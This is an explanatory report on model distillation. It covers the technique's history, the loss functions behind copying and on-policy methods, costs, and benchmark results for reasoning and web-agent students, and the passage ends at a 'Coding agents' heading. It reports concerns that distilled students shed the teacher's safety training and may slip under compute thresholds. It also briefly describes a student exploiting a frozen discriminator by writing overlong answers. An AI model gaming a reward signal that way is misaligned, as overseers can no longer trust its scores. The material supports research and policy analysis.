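# Does training on other models' outputs change how dangerous AI capabilities spread?

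## What it means to train one model on another's outputs

Distillation is training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. For the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, these outputs are mostly text. A developer sends the teacher a large number of questions or tasks, keeps the answers, and trains the student to write answers like them. Often the developer doesn't own the teacher and buys the answers through its API, the paid interface that any business customer uses.

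Developers have trained models on other models' outputs for years, largely to make small, cheap versions of their own models. In 2026 the practice became a security issue. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, accused three Chinese developers of large-scale copying. In November, Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) raised the prospect that the practice could undercut US limits on selling advanced chips to China. Beyond the commercial dispute, there is a safety concern that if a model can learn programming from another model's outputs, perhaps it can also learn to break into computers that way.

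### How a language model is built

A language model predicts text one small piece at a time. Its predictions depend on its weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers that training gradually adjusts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides training into stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples from across the internet, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result, called a base model, has learned a great deal about the world but does little more than continue text, so it makes a poor assistant.

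Post-training turns a pretrained model into something useful. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to predict those answers word by word. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and training makes it more likely to produce attempts like the ones that were rewarded. The reward may reflect human preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Many current models also write out step-by-step working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Many developers hide this trace from customers.

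A teacher's text can be used at any of these stages. It fits most naturally into supervised fine-tuning, where the example answers can come from a machine as easily as from a person. Nathan Lambert, who trains open models at the research institute Ai2, says it is mainly used there and in "mid-training", a phase of further text prediction between the two big stages. His article *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* puts the size of such a dataset at roughly a million prompts. Reinforcement learning leaves less room for a teacher's text because the student has to learn from its own attempts, and generating them takes most of the computing, as Lambert noted earlier in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in his newsletter Interconnects. A teacher can still write the tasks or grade the attempts.

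### From matched probabilities to copied text

"Distillation" once had a narrower meaning. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) built on earlier work by Rich Caruana to compress a large, unwieldy model (the teacher) into a small one (the student). They trained the student to match the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible answer, including the wrong ones. An image classifier shown a BMW may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a far smaller one, and the ratio between the two carries information that the label "BMW" leaves out. On handwritten digits, a small network made 146 test errors after ordinary training and 74 after it also learned to match the large network, which itself made 67. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training material. After they corrected the student's learned bias against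 answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, having learned what a 3 looks like only from the teacher's probabilities on other digits.

Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, moved closer to today's practice. Working on machine translation, they had the teacher translate the training sentences, then trained the student on those translations as if people had written them. Each translation was only one of many the teacher might have written, and in their German–English test it held on average 1.3% of the teacher's total probability. The method still worked, and their best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss of quality.

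Seven years later, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford applied the method to a general assistant in *Alpaca*. They bought 52,000 answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003 for under $500 and spent under $100 on computing to fine-tune a small model from Meta. In blind comparisons, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89. That result deserves some suspicion, because the judges were five of the project's own student authors and the test leaned towards tasks like writing emails. The group also found that Alpaca made things up more readily than text-davinci-003, and that it got the capital of Tanzania wrong.

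Most people now use "distillation" to mean Alpaca's method. Outside customers can't use the 2015 method because commercial APIs don't reveal the probabilities it needs. In *SODA*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the text-only setting black-box distillation, and call it white-box when the student's developer can see the teacher's probabilities. US security agencies also define the term broadly. According to Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*, they define "knowledge distillation", the old technical name, as training a less capable model on another's outputs. The working definition of distillation is therefore the broad one, training a student on a teacher's outputs.

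### Three things it is not

Alpaca is a useful example because its ingredients are easy to tell apart. Meta supplied the weights of the starting model, and a published paper, Self-Instruct, supplied the procedure for generating questions. People wrote 175 seed examples. OpenAI's model wrote the 52,000 answers, which are the only ingredient that makes Alpaca a case of distillation.

Stealing a model's weights gives someone more than distilling it does. Hinton and colleagues criticized the tendency to equate a model's knowledge with its parameter values and proposed treating that knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs. In those terms, someone who steals the weights gets the whole mapping, including the parts nobody has ever queried, and can run it the same day. A distiller sees the mapping only at the inputs they query, and still needs a base model and the computing power to train it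 on the answers. The law may also treat the two differently. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, asks whether distillation is theft if nobody can hold copyright in a model's outputs. Contracts can still restrict distillation. When the Stanford group bought answers from text-davinci-003, OpenAI's terms already barred using it to develop competing models.

Copying a published method is also not distillation. The developers of a model called MiMo-V2-Flash named a technique for merging several specialist teachers into one student, and NVIDIA then used it for Nemotron 3 Ultra, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026). NVIDIA could do that without training on any of MiMo's outputs. This distinction matters when explaining why a following developer caught up, because good papers and good teacher text can produce the same rise in scores.

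Training on human text looks more similar, since the student trains on a textbook the same way it trains on a teacher model's transcript. But a textbook covers only what its author chose to include, while a developer paying by usage can have a teacher model write ten thousand worked solutions to whichever kind of problem the student keeps failing.

### Four cases that strain the definition

Base models now learn from a web that contains many AI-written pages. It seems better to call this background exposure and keep "distillation" for deliberate use of another model's outputs, since a literal reading of the definition would make every new model a student of every popular chatbot. In background exposure, nobody chose the prompts or aimed the answers at a weakness in the new model, and the AI-written text is mixed with much more material from other sources. The exposure still complicates the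 evidence, because traces of another model's outputs don't by themselves prove that anyone deliberately trained on them.

A developer that trains a smaller model on the outputs of its own larger one is distilling. Google did this for Gemma 3. According to Hugging Face, the Qwen3 team did too, and reported that distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning in about a tenth of the computing hours. The training itself gives no rival a new skill. But once the student models are released for anyone to download, as Gemma and Qwen models are, authorised distillation has spread the skill further than most unauthorised distillation could.

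Training one model on another's outputs includes training it on the other model's grades. Anthropic reported that one of the accused developers had Claude mark answers against a rubric, for use as the reward in reinforcement learning. The student in this set-up is never trained on text that Claude wrote, but grades are also outputs, and they shift the student's behaviour towards what the teacher scores highly. This is a form of on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own attempts and the teacher scores or corrects them. How much the student learns depends on how detailed the marking is. Scoring every word of an attempt gives far more guidance than a single mark at the end, which helps only a student that can already produce a decent attempt now and then.

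Distillation is hardest to identify when it happens through an intermediate model. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert imagines a developer who uses a GPT model's answers to train a small tool that turns PDFs into clean text, and then trains a new model on the text. Lambert asks, "Is this final model distilled from GPT?" It seems to be, but only barely, because the new model learns what the PDFs contain and GPT only helped tidy the text. Other chains can pass on more of the first model's skill. The same essay describes NVIDIA's recent Nemotron models as in large part distilled from Chinese open models. If some of those Chinese models learned to write code from Claude, some of Claude's skill may have reached NVIDIA's models without NVIDIA ever sending Claude a prompt. A useful test is whether the skill plausibly came down the chain, however many models are in it.

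None of these verdicts depends on permission, because a student model learns the same thing from the same text whether or not the copying was authorised. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes authorised from unauthorised copying. Lambert objects to the phrase "distillation attack" because it associates an ordinary technique with the misconduct of a few users. Both points are relevant to law and blame.

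### Dangerous capabilities and open weights

A dangerous capability is a skill that could materially help someone cause large-scale harm, such as writing working cyber exploits or aiding weapons development. *PropensityBench* (2025) lists 30 of them across cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation, which is a model's ability to keep itself running and spread. Developers set their own thresholds. One company's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sets the threshold for weapons at expert-level interactive instruction that would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy one. The help must also go "beyond other publicly available research or tools". Read literally, this means that once a model trained on another's outputs has the skill and is free to download, it counts as a publicly available tool, and the next model to match it provides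 no help beyond what is already available.

Such models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters, run them privately and modify them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts them only several months behind the leading closed models. It also notes that testers have to consider what an open-weight model could do after malicious fine-tuning, because no one can stop a downloader from trying it.

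### The argument in four premises

The case that distillation changes how dangerous capabilities spread appears in company posts, government memos and policy papers, usually in pieces. Put together it runs:

1. Valuable skills pass from teacher to student through text alone.
2. Dangerous skills are among them, even when the teacher refuses harmful requests.
3. Acquiring skills this way is much cheaper or faster than developing them independently.
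4. Existing rules and tests do not register it.

Distillation, which trains a student model on another model's outputs, lets more developers obtain dangerous capabilities, sooner and at lower cost than they otherwise could. Governments and evaluators notice this late. If the student is an open-weight model, anyone with suitable hardware can obtain those capabilities.

Hardly anyone denies outright that a model can gain skills by training on another model's outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading ones. But people disagree about which skills transfer and how completely. Interconnects mentions many cases in which training on a particular teacher model's answers unexpectedly made the student model worse.

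The second premise contains two claims. The first is that the student loses the teacher's safeguards, and the second is that it gains the teacher's dangerous skill. Anthropic considers the first likely, and Frontier Model Forum writes that distilled models keep strong coding abilities "while having learned little, if any, of the safety training". The second claim doesn't follow from the first, and neither document offers an experiment to show it. Losing the safeguards matters much less if the student never gains the dangerous skill. Training on harmless answers might transfer that skill if it is mostly general ability applied to a harmful purpose, but this is less likely if it is mostly specific knowledge that a refusing teacher never writes down.

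The third premise is the most openly disputed. Anthropic holds that the Chinese developers' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Lambert doubts that distillation was a crucial factor even in their post-training, and in his later piece he argues that its contribution is shrinking as reinforcement learning grows. *Distillation AI Systems*, from ASIS International, reports a memo in which White House official Michael Kratsios wrote that copying lets foreign developers release products that seem to perform comparably "on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost". The qualifier "select benchmarks" significantly limits his claim. The conclusion depends on this premise more than on any other, because if a developer that is behind would have reached the same capability on its own a month later, distillation changes little besides the developer's costs.

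Some laws apply extra duties to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that distillation can yield comparable capabilities for substantially less computation, "potentially keeping them below regulatory thresholds entirely". "Potentially" is a fair qualifier because a student starts from a base model, and whether the FLOP used to train that base model count towards the student's total depends on how the rule is written.

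## How a student learns from text alone

For a skill to pass through text, training has to turn sample answers into changes in the student's weights. Developers usually do this with supervised fine-tuning. The mathematics of this method explains why copying works and what copying leaves out.

### Copying whole answers

Before training, the developer filters the teacher's answers. For a maths problem, the developer may discard every solution with a wrong final answer. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) trained small models to operate a web browser using only the teacher runs that had completed the task.

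Training then makes the student more likely to write the surviving answers itself. A student gives any answer y to a prompt x some probability, q(y|x). This is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token, or small piece of text, in turn. Training minimises the loss

L = −E[log q(y|x)]

where E is the average over answers drawn from the teacher, whose own distribution is p. The loss is low when the student would probably have written the teacher's answer anyway. This is the sequence-level distillation that Kim and Rush introduced for translation.

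The developer never sees p, yet minimising L pulls the student towards it. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, of his course on post-training, gives the proof. For a single prompt, the loss is a sum over every answer the teacher might write. Adding and subtracting the same quantity, Σ p log p, splits it in two:

L = −Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log(p/q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p), the teacher's entropy, measures how varied the teacher's answers are and does not depend on the student. Training can therefore lower the loss only by lowering KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's and is zero only when the two match. Training on sampled text thus has the same target as training on the teacher's full probabilities, but it is noisier because each answer is one draw from a very large set. If the developer filters out the teacher's mistakes,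 the target p becomes the distribution of accepted answers, which may be better than what the teacher normally writes.

Suppose a teacher solves a certain kind of problem with algebra 70% of the time and with a diagram the other 30%. A student that uses algebra 99% of the time and a diagram the other 1% scores 0.78 on this divergence. If it never used a diagram, the divergence would be infinite, because the student would give zero probability to something the teacher writes. The student therefore has to cover everything the teacher might write. Writing nonsense raises the divergence much less. A student that writes nonsense a tenth of the time, and otherwise splits its answers 70 to 30 between algebra and diagrams, has a divergence of only 0.11, even if the teacher never writes nonsense.

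A small student may lack the capacity to cover the full range of its teacher's answers. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a toy teacher whose answers, numbers from 0 to 9, clustered around several peaks, and a student that could represent only one peak. When trained by plain copying, the student spread its probability across all ten numbers, including those the teacher rarely chose. Chen and colleagues point to a related problem. Because the student sees only good answers, it never learns which of its own to stop writing.

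A student can still learn by copying if it has enough examples. In *On-Policy Distillation*, the AI company Thinking Machines reports fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter base model on 400,000 prompts with worked answers from a larger model. The student then scored 60% on AIME 2024, a hard American mathematics competition for school students. Later gains require more examples than early ones, and the company estimated that reaching 70% by copying alone would take about 2 million prompts.

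### Learning from the student's own attempts

In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores each token of the student's own answer, and training minimises the divergence in the other direction:

KL(q‖p) = E[log q(y|x) − log p(y|x)]

where y now comes from the student. In the example above, the student that uses algebra 99% of the time has a divergence of only 0.31 by this measure, and dropping diagrams entirely would raise it only to 0.36. For the student that writes nonsense the divergence is infinite. On-policy distillation therefore lets the student settle on one good method, but it heavily penalises anything the teacher would never write.

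Thinking Machines compares plain copying to watching a grandmaster play excellent moves in positions a novice rarely reaches. Reinforcement learning is like playing alone and being told only who won, and on-policy distillation adds a coach who grades every move. In one of the company's examples, a student model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and didn't account for the ice melting. Scoring based on the teacher's probabilities penalised the words where the reasoning went wrong, but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the earlier words.

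The extra detail explains why on-policy distillation took the Qwen team about a tenth of the GPU hours that reinforcement learning did. Their student scored 55.0% on AIME 2024 after plain copying. Reinforcement learning raised that score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800.

Someone distilling a closed model can't use this method directly, because it requires log p, the teacher's log probability for each token the student wrote, which closed interfaces don't provide. The student and teacher must also normally divide text into the same tokens. Lambert says this is partly why on-policy distillation works best within one developer's family of models.

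The method is also limited to answers the student already produces occasionally, because the teacher scores only what the student writes. Fine-tuning on the teacher's text makes new kinds of answers possible without the teacher's probabilities, so not having them matters less.

### Two substitutes for the missing probabilities

Chi and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research, replaced the teacher's probabilities with a second model. In their generative adversarial distillation, or GAD, a discriminator learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's and gives each answer a score, D. The student, G, tries to raise the score of its own answers. The two models train against each other on

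max over G, min over D: E[−log σ(D(y) − D(G(x)))]

Here y is the teacher's answer, G(x) is the student's, and σ turns the gap between their scores into a probability. The discriminator lowers the expression by widening the gap, and the student raises it by closing the gap. The student learns by reinforcement learning, with its own answer's score as the reward. Both models start with a round of training on the teacher's answers.

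The discriminator has to keep learning throughout training. When Chi and colleagues froze it, the student began to exploit its weaknesses after about 300 steps, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's. When the discriminator kept learning, GAD stayed stable for thousands of steps. Training a 14-billion-parameter student on GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts took about 30 hours on 16 H100 chips.

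SODA, the method from Chen and colleagues, does without the discriminator. Before any training, the student answers every prompt once. The developer pairs each of these answers, y⁻, with the teacher's answer to the same prompt, y⁺, and assumes the teacher's is better. After a short round of plain copying, which produces a warmed-up student q₀, training minimises

L = −E[log σ(β log(q(y⁺|x)/q₀(y⁺|x)) − β log(q(y⁻|x)/q₀(y⁻|x)))]

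The two ratios measure how much more or less likely each answer has become since the warm-up, and β sets how strongly training responds to them. The loss falls as the teacher's answer becomes more likely relative to the student's old one. Chen and colleagues call this method semi-on-policy because the bad examples come from the student itself but never change. Scores fell by about one to two points when the bad examples came from other models instead.

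Both groups trained students on GPT-5-Chat's answers to chat prompts, then had GPT-4o grade each student's answers against its own. A score of 50 means the answers were rated as good as GPT-4o's, and the teacher, GPT-5-Chat, scored 51.7.

| Student | Before training | Plain copying | GAD | SODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 51.5 |
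| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 51.8 |

On these prompts, GAD gained 0.5 to 1.6 points over plain copying, and SODA gained 1.5 to 2.3. Across these prompts and three other test sets, SODA matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 comparisons. It also took about 4 hours instead of 40 and used 27% less memory.

These scores are weak evidence about difficult skills. The largest student in the GAD experiments, with 14 billion parameters, scored 50.0 before any distillation, 1.7 points behind its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, so the test barely separates the two models. After GAD the student scored 52.1, slightly above its teacher, but this doesn't show that it had become the better model.

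In later tests, *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that GAD usually beat plain copying, but on chat prompts the smallest student scored 42.6 with GAD and 43.0 without it. The paper traces this weakness to the reward. Reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same prompt, but a discriminator can become good at recognizing the teacher's answers while giving all the student's attempts nearly the same score. Forcing those scores apart raised the smallest student's result to 44.7. SODA has a different limit, since it assumes the teacher's answer is always better than the student's. Chen and colleagues expect that assumption to weaken at around 72 billion parameters, which makes SODA less useful to a developer whose model is close to the teacher's level.

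### Grading, setting tasks and correcting mistakes

A teacher can also mark the student's work in words. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher, GPT-5.2-chat, several of its own solutions to a problem and several attempts by a 4-billion-parameter student. The teacher wrote a checklist of 4 to 12 weighted criteria, such as "Produces an explicit final answer", then marked each attempt against it. The reward for each attempt was the share of weighted points it earned.

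The student's score on AIME 2024 rose from 24.2% to 65.0%. In the same set-up, it reached only 27.5% with GAD and 62.5% when the teacher gave one overall mark. The group then switched to an open teacher to compare learning from text with learning from probabilities. The student scored 26.7% with plain copying, 47.9% with on-policy distillation using the teacher's probabilities, and 63.3% with written checklists. Given one correct and one incorrect solution, the checklists ranked the correct one higher about 90% of the time. The teacher's probabilities did so only about 35% of the time, which is worse than chance, apparently because they depended more on familiar wording than on sound reasoning.

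However, the jump from 24% to 65% overstates how much the student learned from the teacher, because both scores come from a mode in which the student answers without extended reasoning. With extended reasoning on, the same student scored 70.4% before this training and 75.4% after it. Much of the larger gain was probably ability the student already had, which the marking brought out. Even so, Hong and colleagues put the interface costs of the whole procedure at about $1,500, so withholding probabilities is a weak barrier if a teacher will mark the student's work. Lambert doubts that developers get much from this at scale, calling graders in reinforcement learning "messy" and the strongest models too expensive to use that way.

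Teacher models also write tasks. A developer can give a model a few example problems and ask for thousands more, which Lambert's lecture lists as a routine use of machine-written data. It may be one of the more valuable uses, because he thinks prompts are often the hardest part of a dataset to obtain, especially prompts that come with a working software environment for later reinforcement learning.

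Ishmam and Marino had a teacher model correct a student model's failed attempts at web tasks. The teacher found the first mistake in each failed run and rewrote the student's reasoning, notes and actions from that point on. In one run, the student had bought juice and needed a cocktail mix next, but it clicked a search box. The teacher replaced that click with a return to the shop's page and added the juice's confirmation code to the notes. Students trained on such corrections scored 5.5 to 10.7 percentage points higher than students trained by copying, reinforcement learning or other editing methods.

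The corrections worked less well when written in the teacher's own style. The fine-tuning loss is largest on the words the student finds most surprising, and those were mostly the teacher's phrasing. The corrected actions accounted for only a few percent of the loss, so the student was mostly trained to sound like the teacher. Ishmam and Marino had the teacher imitate the student's style and gave more weight to the reasoning that made the right action more likely. Style may also help explain why, as Lambert observed, the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected model and open projects have struggled to switch to the strongest models.

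### Why the working is worth more than the answer

The answer to a competition problem might be a single number. Fine-tuning on that answer alone makes the number more likely after that question but teaches the student little it can use on other questions. A full reasoning trace contains thousands of tokens, and each one trains the student to choose the next step given the solution so far.

Public datasets have grown in both the number of prompts and the number of tokens per prompt. By the counts in Lambert's lecture, Alpaca had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, or roughly 190 tokens per prompt. OpenThoughts 3, a reasoning dataset from 2025, has 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens, or more than 8,000 per prompt.

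*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) measured how much a teacher's written reasoning helps a student. A web agent trained on a teacher's actions and full reasoning completed 41.5% of test tasks, compared with 33.6% when the reasoning was removed. Cutting off each block of reasoning was worse than removing it. The student completed 31.0% of tasks with a 500-character limit and 26.8% with a 250-character limit, probably because it learned to stop reasoning partway through. A student trained on the outputs of a teacher with a larger thinking budget completed only 24.4%, probably because that teacher did more of its reasoning in hidden thinking and included less of it in the text.

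Many developers hide their models' reasoning, so customers may get only a summary or just the answer. Either is poorer training material than the full reasoning. Lambert thinks data without the reasoning would be very hard to train on. Open-weight models have become more popular as teachers partly because anyone running one can read everything it writes, including its reasoning.

### Where copying fits in a modern pipeline

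Copying a teacher's outputs mostly comes early in training, before reinforcement learning. It gives a base model a first version of a behaviour, such as working through a physics problem or using a programming tool, which reinforcement learning then builds on. The order matters because reinforcement learning has nothing to reward if the student fails every attempt at a task. A few thousand teacher solutions may be enough for the student to succeed occasionally.

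Lambert describes the first fine-tuning as the start of "a long, strenuous process" of generating more data, filtering it and running extensive reinforcement learning. How much that first step contributes to the finished model is disputed.

Many developers now finish training by merging specialist models, using their own models as teachers. The MiMo-V2-Flash team named this technique. According to *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), the team starts with a round of fine-tuning, then uses reinforcement learning to train specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, and merges them through on-policy distillation. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same approach with twelve specialists. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among the other models built this way.

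In *MOPD* (2026), merging the specialist teachers into one student closed 91% to 95% of the gap between the student and those teachers in every area tested. In the same experiments, training was stable only when the teachers shared the student's origin, so a rival's model would be a poor choice for this stage even if its probabilities were available. An outside teacher therefore influences the student mainly through the text used at the start, although anything a specialist learned from that text can reach the final model through the merge.

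The final round may not have to be on-policy. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which carefully tuned copying matched on-policy training. If that result holds up, some of the on-policy advantage in earlier comparisons came from weak baselines, and a developer limited to text is missing less than those comparisons suggest.

### What a million answers cost

A typical fine-tuning set has a million prompts. If the teacher model writes 4,000 tokens for each, the developer has to buy 4 billion tokens. That costs $40,000 at $10 per million tokens, or $200,000 at $50 per million, which is roughly the highest rate the Stanford group could have paid for Alpaca's answers in 2023.

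A low-end pre-training run for a leading model uses 20,000 chips for 30 days, or 14.4 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $29 million, more than 140 times the higher data bill. The data bill leaves out some costs, including the text sent to the teacher and the answers that filtering removes. But a developer who kept only one answer in four would still spend less than 3% as much on data as on the training run.

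The comparison is a little unfair, because answers bought from the teacher replace human work rather than pre-training. Lambert estimates that one human judgement of which of two answers is better costs $1 to $10 or more, so a million would cost at least $1 million. Writing a full solution to a hard problem takes a person far longer.

Fine-tuning on the answers is also cheap. At the same $2 an hour per chip, the 30-hour GAD run on 16 chips would cost about $1,000. A developer who starts from a free open-weight base model can therefore complete the copying stage for little more than the price of the answers, and doesn't face large costs until reinforcement learning.

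## Reasoning, coding and agent skills that copy readily

So far, models trained on another model's outputs have improved most at mathematics, answering science questions, programming, and using websites and command lines, sometimes from little more than a thousand examples.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, along with several smaller models that it had trained on R1's answers. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company made the smaller models by fine-tuning open models, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, on 800,000 samples generated with R1. It did not use reinforcement learning on the smaller models, so their gains come from copying alone.

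The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved on a single attempt. The AIME problems are again from the 2024 mathematics competition. MATH has easier competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four answer choices each.

| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
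| Student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |

The largest student kept most of the ability of its teacher, DeepSeek-R1, on all three tests. The two models are closer in size than their total parameter counts suggest, because DeepSeek-R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. Smaller students scored a little lower on MATH and much lower on AIME and GPQA. The smallest still beat GPT-4o, which doesn't write out long reasoning, on both mathematics tests. On GPQA it scored far below GPT-4o and not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

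*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an article by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates from these scores that copying cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. The training text was only about 4 billion tokens, or roughly 5,000 per sample. Epoch AI is suspicious of such a large difference between the two tests and warns that distilled models may be tuned to particular benchmarks.

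The MATH figure also overstates the benefit of copying. DeepSeek trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model for more than 10,000 steps using only reinforcement learning, with no teacher text. It reached 91.6% on MATH, less than three points behind the distilled model of the same size. Much of the apparent benefit on MATH therefore comes from learning to reason at length, which a developer with enough computing power can achieve without a teacher. The teacher made a much bigger difference on AIME, where the distilled model scored 72.6% and the other model 47.0%. The teacher may matter even more for small models. An older Qwen mathematics model with 7 billion parameters reached only 22.3% on AIME through reinforcement learning, compared with 55.5% for the distilled model of that size, although the two had different starting points.

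### Which examples teach reasoning

An outside group has since repeated DeepSeek's result and improved on it. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on how to build a reasoning dataset. In each, they changed one step of the recipe and fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 31,600 examples. They then used the best recipe to build the OpenThoughts 3 dataset, which has 850,000 examples in mathematics, 250,000 in programming and 100,000 in science. The teacher was QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba.

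The resulting student scored 53.3% on AIME 2025, up from 8.0% before training, while DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student scored 38.0%. The group didn't use that test until it had settled the recipe, so the score doesn't come from tuning the data to the test. The reported lead on GPQA is larger, at 20.5 points, but it is doubtful because Guha and colleagues measured DeepSeek's student at 33.2%, while DeepSeek reports 49.1%. By DeepSeek's figure, the lead would be less than five points.

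The choice of questions had a large effect. When DeepSeek-R1 provided all the answers, the student trained on the best source of programming questions had an average score 17.2 points higher than the student trained on the worst. Using only the two best sources worked better than mixing sixteen, by about five points. Picking questions that another model rated as difficult or answered at length also helped. Asking the teacher the same question up to 16 times worked about as well as finding new questions, so a developer with a modest set of good questions can enlarge its dataset by paying for more answers.

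Models trained on QwQ-32B's outputs did better than those trained on DeepSeek-R1's in the group's experiments, even though DeepSeek-R1 itself scores 8 points higher than QwQ-32B on GPQA and 23 points higher on JEEBench, a test built from Indian engineering entrance exams. This fits Lambert's remark that the best teacher is often an unexpected model.

All of these teachers were open models with visible reasoning, so the results don't show that a customer of a closed model would do as well.

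### Web agents

An agent repeatedly reads a web page or a terminal, reasons about it, clicks or types something, and reads the result. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt. Developers can fine-tune models on trajectories just as they do on written answers, and several of the teacher models used for this are closed.

In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (April 2026), Xing Han Lù and Siva Reddy had Google's Gemini 3 Pro invent 3,000 tasks on six websites, including a shop and a discussion forum, and then attempt them. The same model judged the attempts, and 2,322 passed. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, on the attempts that passed. They tested it on WebArena, which uses the same six sites but different tasks, written by people.

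The student completed 41.5% of the tasks, ahead of GPT-4o at 31.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 36.0%. Both of those models date from 2024 and were already old when the study appeared. The teacher is a better yardstick, and so are tests on sites that played no part in the training:

| Test | Student before | Student after | Teacher | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (training sites, new tasks) | 31.0 | 41.5 | 51.2 | 52% |
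| MiniWoB (very short tasks) | 63.2 | 69.0 | 74.7 | 50% |
| WorkArena, level 1 (business software) | 33.3 | 51.5 | 79.7 | 39% |
| VisualWebArena (tasks with images) | 28.5 | 33.9 | 49.0 | 26% |
| WorkArena++, level 2 (longer business tasks) | 2.2 | 9.7 | 41.6 | 19% |

The business software looks nothing like the training sites, so the student must have learned something more general, probably routines such as filling in forms and reading tables. In one shop task, the original model spent ten steps browsing filters and then returned the wrong order, while the trained model found the right one in two steps. But the last row suggests that these routines help much less with long tasks.

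Ishmam and Marino, who had a teacher correct a student's failed web tasks, measured how much the teacher's writing style gets in the way. Their measure, which they call the perplexity premium, is the extra surprise per token that the student meets in the teacher's correction compared with its own text:

Π = −(1/n\*) Σ log q(y\*ᵢ) + (1/n) Σ log q(yᵢ)

Here q is the student's probability for each token given what came before, y\* is the teacher's correction with n\* tokens, and y is the student's own response at the same point, with n tokens. At a premium of zero, the correction is no more surprising than the student's own writing. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise. It could be up to ten times higher in the teacher's reasoning than in the student's, which is a premium of about 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten.

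With GPT-5.5 as the teacher, plain copying raised a 4-billion-parameter student's score on a set of web tasks from 1.0% to 29.8%. The full method, with corrections in the student's own style, raised it to 41.1%. The same training with corrections in the teacher's style reached only 33.0%. Letting the student restyle the teacher's corrections afterwards lowered the score to 25.9%, presumably because the rewriting damaged the reasoning.

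The choice of teacher also mattered. Ishmam and Marino's student scored 33.3% when Claude Opus 5 wrote the corrections instead of GPT-5.5. Even the best student scored far below GPT-5.5's 70.9%, and on live websites every method they tried stayed below 8%. Students copied these skills readily only in the sense that they improved a great deal from little data.

### Coding agents

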